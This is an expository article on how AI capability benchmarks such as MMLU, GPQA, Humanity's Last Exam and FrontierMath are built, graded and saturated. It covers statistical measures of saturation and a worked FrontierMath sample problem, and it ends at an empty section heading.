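# Frontier mathematics and abstract-reasoning benchmarks as measures of AI capability

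## Benchmarks, scores and what it means for a test to saturate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write computer code and work through mathematical problems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments, customers and safety researchers treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do. A benchmark serves this purpose only while better models score reliably higher on it. For several years the standard benchmarks were knowledge exams, and the strongest models all came to score near the maximum on one after another. Evaluators then turned to harder material, in particular research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) and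 puzzles or games whose rules the solver must work out on the spot (the ARC-AGI series).

### How a model takes a test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To test a model, an evaluator sends it a prompt containing the question and any instructions, and the model continues the text one token at a time. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used a very simple form of this procedure. Each prompt introduced multiple-choice questions on a subject, gave up to five solved examples, and ended with the new question, its four options and the word "Answer". OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned a probability to each of the tokens A, B, C and D, and the evaluators took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model could not write out any working first.

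Current models usually work through a problem step by step before giving an answer. This working is called a chain of thought, and many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much of it they do. Evaluators may also supply tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including its prompt, tools, memory and limits. A score therefore applies to a model in one particular set-up. For example, *All evaluations*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, lists one top score under Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, with Opus 4.8 as a fallback model.

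Grading depends on the form of the answer. For multiple choice, a program compares letters. Free answers are harder to grade because a correct formula can be written in more than one way, so evaluators often ask another language model whether the answer matches the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which documents the company's methods, describes several kinds of grading as of October 2026. A language model checks the answers to HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level academic questions. Automatic tests determine whether the model being tested passes each task in Terminal-Bench, where it works at a computer's command line. For FrontierCode, which asks for changes to open-source software, the company combines such tests with a language model that judges the work against a written rubric. Many mathematics questions are final-answer problems, in which only the result is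 graded, so a model that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets full credit.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task only if the model solves it all k times. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, but its chance of four successes is 0.9⁴, about 66%. A benchmark that counts the best of several attempts can therefore hide this unreliability completely. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the gap with 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't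 steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right in one attempt and 100% when one success was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated runs and variants.

Developers train language models on much of the public web, so a benchmark that anyone can download may well end up in the training data. This is called contamination, and it can let a model reproduce an answer without solving the problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Some benchmark makers therefore withhold problems or solutions from developers. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index are private in this way.

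### How the knowledge tests were used up

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020. They built it because models had reached human level on two earlier language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, collected from practice examinations and course material. Guessing scores 25% on average. Unspecialised online workers scored 34.5%, and the authors estimated expert level at about 89.8%, based partly on real examination results and partly on what they call an educated guess. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance.

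In March 2022 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported an MMLU score of 67.6% for the Chinchilla model, already above the 63.4% that expert forecasters had predicted for June 2023. By January 2025 leading models scored above 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder successor. MMLU has since fallen out of use for frontier models. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) reviewed the public results of four leading models in August 2026 and found no MMLU score for any of them. The best score in their survey was 90.6%, from the Indian model Sarvam-105B.

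GPQA, released in November 2023, has fewer and harder questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote all 448 so that a web search would not settle the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access, while experts in the field scored 65%. The subset that became standard, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Scores began at 39% with GPT-4, and Agarwal and Jain list 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In May 2026 *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described the set as meaningfully distinguishing the best systems, but by October Artificial Analysis listed it as a legacy evaluation, along with MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of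 MMLU.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in response to this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects. Examples in Riemer and Peter (2026) include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and saying how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes how the organisers tested submissions on the leading models of the day before human experts reviewed them. The first scores were therefore low partly because questions those models could answer easily were unlikely to be included.

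Most early models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25% for Grok 4 on the 2,158 questions that need no image. In February 2026 *Watson & Holmes* put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38%. Artificial Analysis later reported 55.5% on the text-only questions, and Agarwal and Jain report 64.7% for Claude Opus 5 with tools in August 2026. Scores have clearly risen, but these figures are not directly comparable. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people routinely mix scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only part, while the official leaderboard concentrates on models without tools. Artificial Analysis has moved the full exam to its legacy list too, and now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions selected from it.

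### Three meanings of "saturated"

People call a benchmark saturated when models match human performance on it, when their scores come close to the maximum, or when the scores of the best models no longer differ reliably. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Human performance is a poor marker of saturation, partly because it depends on which humans are tested. On MMLU, it could mean the 34.5% scored by non-specialists or the 89.8% estimated for experts. A test can also still distinguish between models that score well above human performance. If one model scored 80% on the full GPQA set and another scored 90%, both would beat the experts' 65%, but 448 questions are easily enough to show that the second model is better.

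A score near the maximum is better evidence of saturation, but the highest achievable score is often uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI examined tasks that models kept failing and found many whose automatic checks reject correct solutions. Scores on such a test level off below 100% however good the models become. But a very large, error-free test can still distinguish between models that score near the maximum. With 10,000 questions, a gap between 97% and 99% is far too large to be due to chance.

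Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the loss of reliable discriminative power among the top models, meaning that a test's scores no longer reliably separate models of different ability. Under their full definition, the top models must be statistically alike and approaching the highest level that the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. LiveBench, a test that its makers update regularly, fits the description of stagnation. Its five best models scored within 1.1 points of one another at about 79%, leaving a fifth of the marks unclaimed.

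Saturation in this sense need not be a defect. If the questions are sound and the top models answer nearly all of them, the models have mastered that task, and the test is no longer useful for ranking them.

### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues turned this definition into a number and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' own model reports from January 2022 to November 2025. For each benchmark they took the five best scores from a leaderboard, s₁ down to s₅, and compared the gap between the best and the fifth with the error one would expect from chance. The standard error of a score s on n questions, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues put √n in place of n, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would appear almost free of error. The error of the gap is then

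SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and the gap in units of that error is R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the best and the fifth model tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap outgrows the error.

For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The error of this 1-point gap is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is about 0.92. The study's other worked examples follow.

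| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, best to fifth (points) | R | Index S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more). The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than these counts. The index uses √n in place of n, the number of problems, so it treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. With the ordinary formula, the index for MATH-500 drops from 0.92 to about 0.14, although the gap between its first and fifth models would still fail a conventional significance test. In the study's sensitivity check, using the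 full n hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index also has no term for how close scores are to the ceiling, so LiveBench, stagnant at 79%, scores as more saturated than MATH-500 at 99%.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age still had an effect in a joint model that included size, popularity, format and other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that the cause is cumulative exposure, as developers tune successive models against the same fixed benchmark, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish this. Older tests may also be more saturated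 because people wrote them for weaker models. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, in which more questions reduce the error and so lower the saturation index.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple choice. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but mostly because they were 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests resisted saturation better than others of similar age, though the groups differed enough in age to leave some doubt. In the study, ARC-AGI was among the expert-written tests that were still unsaturated, but scores have since risen, and Agarwal and Jain list 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its second version.

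The most surprising of these null results is that Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. They advise designers not to rely on secrecy. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a comparison of four with 56 could easily miss a real benefit. Privacy also guards against contamination, which makes a high score better evidence of ability and has little to do with how long a test lasts. It does not stop models from improving, and a test is no longer useful for ranking models once they have mastered it, even if they did so without memorising the answers.

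### Why developers stop reporting a test

Developers probably stopped reporting MMLU and MATH-500 because the tests had saturated, but Agarwal and Jain warn against assuming this whenever a benchmark disappears from announcements. A developer may also leave a test out because of its cost, for strategic reasons or to present the model in a better light. In Agarwal and Jain's survey, for example, Claude Opus 5 led the four frontier models on SWE-bench Pro, a hard software-engineering test, with 79.2%, but they found no published scores for it on three other coding benchmarks. The best reported results on those three were between 73% and 89%, which leaves room for improvement on each.

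Developers also select the tests that remain in their announcements. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, listed the benchmarks in OpenAI's graphs for its GPT-6.2 models. The list covered science, coding, legal work and office automation, and included one test internal to OpenAI, but it did not include MMLU, GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. He added that such graphs are always chosen to some degree for how they make the models look. To tell whether a benchmark has saturated, readers have to look at the spread of scores among the best models, preferably on a leaderboard that the developers do not run.

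## Why long and unfamiliar problems separate models that knowledge questions cannot

The gap between the best models' scores depends largely on how hard the questions are for them. Questions that all the models answer correctly, or all get wrong, do not help rank them. Research mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles are hard for current models partly because a solution takes many steps and partly because the model cannot have seen the answer before. The answers are also difficult to guess. These features contribute in different ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

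### Where a question is most informative

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities with tests, has a standard way to describe the relation between ability and difficulty. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. As ability rises further, P climbs steeply at first, then more slowly as it approaches 100%. The number a, called the question's discrimination, sets how steep the climb is.

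Suppose two models differ in ability by one unit, and a is 1. On a question that the weaker model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the stronger one has a 73% chance, a gap of 23 points. On an easy question, where the weaker model has a 99% chance, the stronger one has a 99.6% chance, a gap of 0.6 points.

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down a test-taker's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives it as a²P(1 − P) for this curve. When a is 1, the information is 0.25 at a P of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%, so about 25 questions at 99% provide as much information as one at 50%. The formula is symmetric, so a question that a model has a 1% chance of solving is as uninformative as one it has a 99% chance of solving.

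Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were most informative when their difficulty was close to the model's ability, and that high discrimination helped little when it was not. On three of the safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a small minority of questions provided nearly all the information, so the number of questions can greatly overstate how much a test measures. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the information from many questions fell almost to zero, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Some of this drop comes from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, since it largely disappeared once the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

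### How small errors add up

A long problem can lower a very reliable model's success rate from near 100% to the middle of the range. If steps are independent and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. The table compares a model that is 99% reliable on each step with one that is 99.9% reliable.

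| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 0 |

The two models perform almost identically on a single step. The gap between them is widest at about 255 steps and shrinks on longer problems, because the better model eventually fails too. Problems of middling length are therefore best for comparing these two models, and test-makers should use longer ones as models improve.

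Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy makes the manageable task ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model then received words from it, and had to look up each number and add it to a running total. When models had to answer without written working, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best of them got the total wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.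 Models that reason before answering lasted much longer. The longest list that each could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the pᵗ rule held exactly, GPT-5 would be about 99.99% reliable on each word and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%, a difference too small for an ordinary test of single additions to detect.

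The rule did not hold exactly, because in the runs without written working, models made more mistakes per step as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made next, and this was also true of larger models. It was not true of the reasoning models they tested, possibly because those models worked out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

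### When a model can catch its mistakes

The pᵗ rule also assumes that a model never notices an error and goes back. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested this with chains of mathematics problems, where each problem after the first needs a number that depends on the previous answer. A model got credit only if it solved the whole chain. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, when given one at a time. If its success on each problem were independent, it would complete about 51% of five-problem chains at that rate, but it completed only 24.6%. Models often rechecked the problem they were working on but seldom found mistakes in earlier ones, and many stopped before the end of the chain.

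Solving chained problems seems to be a separate skill from solving single ones. Training a small model on chains of four problems raised its success on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%, but raised its score on single problems only from 93.6% to 94.6%. This is good evidence that scores on single problems can hide large differences between models. It also means that developers can train for chained problems directly, so a gap between models on such a test may not last.

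Effective error correction changes the arithmetic completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. They gave every move to a separate call to a language model, and sampled answers until one led its rivals by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

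pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a model is 99% reliable at each step, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts its error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from almost nothing to 99.9%, which removes most of its disadvantage against the 99.9% model. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed more than a million moves without an error, using relatively small models that do no extended reasoning.

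Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step and errors are mostly independent. The researchers also knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps, which nobody knows for an unsolved mathematical problem. Where checking is possible, though, the problem length at which two models differ most increases, and the test partly measures how well each model checks its work.

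Evidence from more realistic tasks supports this, though the cause is somewhat uncertain. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, a research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the results fairly well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%.

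In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which every AI model's failure rate fell as the task went on. Under the typical estimate from that analysis, a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would complete about 6% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under a constant failure rate. On six-minute tasks it would do worse than under a constant rate, completing 84% rather than 93%. For people the failure rate fell even faster. Models may be recovering from early mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern without any recovery, because the attempts that go longest without failing are disproportionately on easy tasks.

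### Unfamiliar problems

Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can probably recall many of the same facts. If nobody has published a problem, a model has to construct the answer rather than recall it.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on problems that require almost no factual knowledge. Its ProofGrid tests use abstract logic, in which the symbols have no outside meaning, and a program checks each proof. The prompt explains the small formal language the model must use. On the competition problems of MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of the proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49%. Gemini and DeepSeek were therefore 45 points apart on the proofs, despite being half a point apart on MATH-500. Inputs and expected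 outputs are only a few pages long, so the models are unlikely to have hit a length limit.

ProofGrid and MATH-500 differ in more than familiarity, since ProofGrid requires a full proof and MATH-500 requires only an answer. The evidence that novelty alone separates models is therefore weak, and Akhtar and colleagues' null result for private benchmarks makes it slightly weaker. A stronger reason to use new problems is that they guard against contamination.

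"Unseen" problems also differ in how new they are. Sinha and colleagues generated fresh sums for every run, so no model could have memorised them, but adding numbers requires no new idea. A new question that can be solved with a textbook method is more demanding, and one that needs a method nobody has used before is more demanding still.

### Answers that cannot be guessed

If one model knows the answers to 10% of a hard set of four-choice questions and another knows 20%, and both guess the rest, they score 32.5% and 40% on average. Guessing shrinks the 10-point gap in knowledge to a 7.5-point gap in scores and adds noise.

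Psychometricians handle this by giving the logistic curve a floor:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance of a lucky guess. With c at 25%, a question loses 40% of its information when the test-taker has an even chance of knowing the answer, and about 77% when that chance is only 10%. Guessing therefore does the most damage on very hard questions, which are the ones needed to compare the strongest models. At a 99% chance of knowing the answer, the loss is only about 25%, and there was little information to lose. A better answer format improves a hard test but cannot make an easy one informative, which may help to explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from free-form answers.

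If the answer is a large whole number or a complicated formula, a model has almost no chance of guessing it blindly. A model without the relevant ability would get about ten of 41 four-choice questions right by guessing, but probably none of 41 questions of this kind. A single correct answer is therefore meaningful even when the overall score is very low. However, it might still be an informed guess, in which the model works out a few small cases, spots a pattern and extends it to the case in the question without any argument that the pattern continues.

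### What 41 problems can show near the ceiling

Hard problems take a lot of work to write and check, so tests made of them tend to be small. If three models solve 39, 40 and 41 problems on a benchmark with 41 private problems, they score 95.1%, 97.6% and 100%. Each increase comes from one more solved problem, though on a chart it may look like steady progress.

The usual standard error is unsuitable here because it is zero for a perfect score and gives the middle model a 95% interval that extends past 100%. Exact binomial intervals avoid both problems. For a perfect score, the lower limit is the success rate p at which a model would get all 41 answers right only 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁴¹ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 91.4%.

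| Problems solved | Score | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 39 of 41 | 95.1% | 83.5% to 99.4% |
| 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 87.1% to 99.9% |
| 41 of 41 | 100% | 91.4% to 100% |

The intervals overlap almost entirely. They estimate how well each model would do on a large pool of similar problems, which is usually what a reader wants to know. Running the models again would show how much their results vary between attempts, but it would not make up for having only 41 problems.

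Since the models faced the same problems, one can also compare them problem by problem. Suppose the top model solved everything the bottom one solved, plus two more. If the models were equally good, two disagreements would favour the same model half the time. Passing the conventional 5% threshold would take six disagreements, all in the top model's favour, so a perfect score would be significantly better only if the weaker model scored 85% or less. Without this pairing, the difference between scores of 95% and 97.5% would be significant only on a test of about 440 problems or more, and detecting a true difference of that size reliably would take more still. One faulty problem could also account for the whole gap between first and second place.

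A test in this condition may still be useful for weaker models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a test obsolete when most models score above 90% on it, but not when only the best two or three score about 95%.

### Do these tests measure reasoning?

One objection is that difficulty alone separates models, regardless of a problem's length or novelty. The logistic curve supports this, because it contains only ability and difficulty. Hard knowledge tests do spread models out, as Humanity's Last Exam did on Akhtar and colleagues' index. A test with many steps can also saturate before a knowledge test. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SWE-bench, because choosing the five models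 with the highest coding scores narrows the range of those scores but not of their science scores.

The objection is largely right about why scores differ, but the source of a question's difficulty also matters. A model can fail a question about hummingbird tendons simply because the fact is obscure. Length can make even familiar material difficult. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed this by putting several old problems into a single prompt. Two related models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored 93.0% and 94.6% on single MATH-500 problems. When they received three to nine problems at once, they averaged 66.8% and 89.0%, so the gap between them grew from 1.6 to 22.2 points.

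Pan and colleagues marked each problem separately, so independent errors would have left these averages unchanged. The averages fell because the models had to handle several problems together, and Pan and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to needlessly long reasoning. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash led the 32-billion-parameter model on single problems, with 97.2%, but fell behind it on groups, with 69.9%. A longer test can therefore separate models by how they divide their effort across problems, even when the evaluator meant to measure mathematical ability.

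The sharpest dispute over whether models can reason has been about their failures on long puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models give only an illusion of thinking, because they fail once a puzzle becomes long enough. The models of the time usually solved the Towers of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more were added. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models knew the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. Their running-total experiment supports this, since models failed even when the prompt supplied the whole plan. If they are right, long problems partly test careful execution, so failure on one is weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

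Another worry is that a model can reach the correct final answer to a problem through an unsound argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3, yet consistently finished in the bottom half of 24 models on ProofGrid. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, while o3 scored 22%. The formal notation may have caused some of its trouble, so the two researchers built a checker that overlooks small slips and finds the first substantial mistake. They found that leading models often had a good strategy for a proof but carried it out badly. Models also wrote proofs containing false steps that the same models rejected when they saw those steps in isolation.

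Models show a similar weakness when they write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In analysis, the study of limits and continuity, models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but a smaller share of their proofs reached 0.9, the score that counted as logically complete. Many proofs were nearly right, and a test that checked only final answers might have given them full marks.

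Proofs are much harder to grade reliably than final answers. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined an automatic grader and found that it gave over a point too much in 10.8% of cases and over a point too little in 12.2%. It sometimes treated a fatal gap as a missing detail. Errors of that size would obscure a difference of one or two problems out of 41. Unless the proofs are in a form that software can check, test-makers have to choose between measuring results precisely and measuring arguments less precisely.

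A model that correctly solves a new problem may have only recombined known techniques. Mathematicians prove many new results this way too, so recombination hardly shows an absence of reasoning, but it does limit what one can infer about problems for which the known techniques are not enough. In *QEDBENCH*, models came close to full marks where a standard procedure applied, such as the residue theorem for certain integrals. Their results were much more uneven in discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as whole numbers and networks, and differed widely even between related subfields. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. Even so, a standard procedure may solve many of the problems in an unpublished set, and a reader cannot tell how many from the score.

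## FrontierMath: how the problems are written, graded and corrected

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, each with one exact answer that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, leading models scored above 90% on older mathematics tests, but none could solve more than 2% of the new problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the benchmark. Better models account for much of that rise, but probably not all. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date come from different tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has many of its answers, which makes its models' scores harder to interpret.

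### Writing a problem

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first version (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished. Its answer had to be a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix or a formula, that a program could compare with the problem writer's answer. Problems also had to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of finding the answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians then checked each problem for mistakes, ambiguities and shortcuts, and assessed its difficulty rating.

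Some authors applied the guessing rule more strictly than others. In the discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallist, one contributor reported treating the rule as a critical constraint. According to the same discussion, another author, Daniel Litt, had written that he never fully took it in. The first contributor thought that the problems varied greatly in how easily a solver could guess the answer.

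Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers, which the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) describes in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and Olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems a student might meet early in a doctorate. These three tiers originally had 300 problems in total, and Epoch AI added 50 more as Tier 4 in July 2025. The Tier 4 contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent a few weeks on a small piece of research in their own field and condensed the result into one question.

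Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for Tier 4, describes this work in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Epoch AI flew thirty people to its headquarters in Berkeley in May 2025 and asked for problems that a professional mathematician would work on, or would give to an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. (Epoch AI's rules for the benchmark as a whole are looser and also allow formulas.) He contrasts FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems, with First Proof, which releases its problems in batches of ten because people have to check the proofs it asks for.

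### A problem by Ken Ono

One of the public samples, by the number theorist Ken Ono, shows how a research topic becomes a single number. It begins with two infinite expressions in a complex number z. If q stands for e^(2πiz), they are

F = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

G = the product, over n = 1, 2, 3, …, of (1 − qⁿ)(1 − q²ⁿ⁻¹)/(1 + qⁿ)

F is one of Ramanujan's "mock theta functions", which specialists in number theory still study. The solver first has to find two primes, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The problem defines ℓ₁ as the smallest prime that meets four conditions:

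- Dividing ℓ₁ by 4 leaves a remainder of 3.
- The class number belonging to √−ℓ₁ is a prime of at least 5, and this prime is ℓ₂. A class number measures how far a number system departs from the ordinary rule that every number has only one factorisation into primes.
- The powers of ℓ₂ leave every possible remainder except 0 on division by ℓ₁.
- The curve Y² = X³ − ℓ₁²X has no points whose coordinates are both fractions or whole numbers, apart from the three obvious ones where Y is 0.

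The answer is ℓ₁ = 227 and ℓ₂ = 5. The smaller primes 131 and 179 also have class number 5, but they fail the condition on powers.

Next, the solver finds the limit α of F − G + F/G − G/F as z approaches ℓ₁/(4ℓ₂), which is 227/20. F and G both grow without limit there, so the solver cannot simply substitute this value into the formulas. But F − G approaches a finite value, and the two ratios both approach 1 and cancel. A published formula reduces the difference to a sum of ten terms, which is about 10 − 2.547i.

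The rest of the problem turns α, a root of a degree-8 polynomial P with whole-number coefficients, into a whole number. The final answer is (P(227) + P(5))⁴/8, which has 74 digits. These last steps add little mathematics, but they make the answer practically impossible to guess.

A solver could still avoid much of the theory by calculating F − G to many decimal places very close to the limit, having a program search for a polynomial that fits the result, and submitting the right number without proving anything. Models have taken similar routes. When Tier 4 appeared, they had solved only three of its problems between them, and according to 量子位 those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified.

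### From the prompt to the score

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the full instructions a model receives. The prompt states the problem and the type of answer, and offers the model two tools. The first runs Python code for up to 30 seconds per call, with standard libraries for algebra and number theory. It saves nothing between calls, so the model must define everything again in each one. The second submits the answer, which must be a Python function called answer() that takes no input and returns the result. Epoch AI's software runs the function and compares the result with the stored solution. A correct answer scores 1, and anything else, including no answer, scores 0.

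A model can use at most 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. If it reaches 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 in November 2025 because models were hitting it increasingly often. GPT-5 scored 25% on the Tier 1–3 problems under the old limit, which it exceeded on 3% of them, and 29% under the new one. Running out of tokens could explain at most 3 of those 4 points, and the rest may be ordinary variation between runs.

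Some published scores come from tests that Epoch AI runs by hand through the developer's website instead of with this harness, usually because no programming interface (API) is available or the interface keeps failing. Models in these tests often have web search, which Epoch AI permits because the problems are not online. Search can help a lot. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

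Technical faults can also lower a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark such problems as wrong.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

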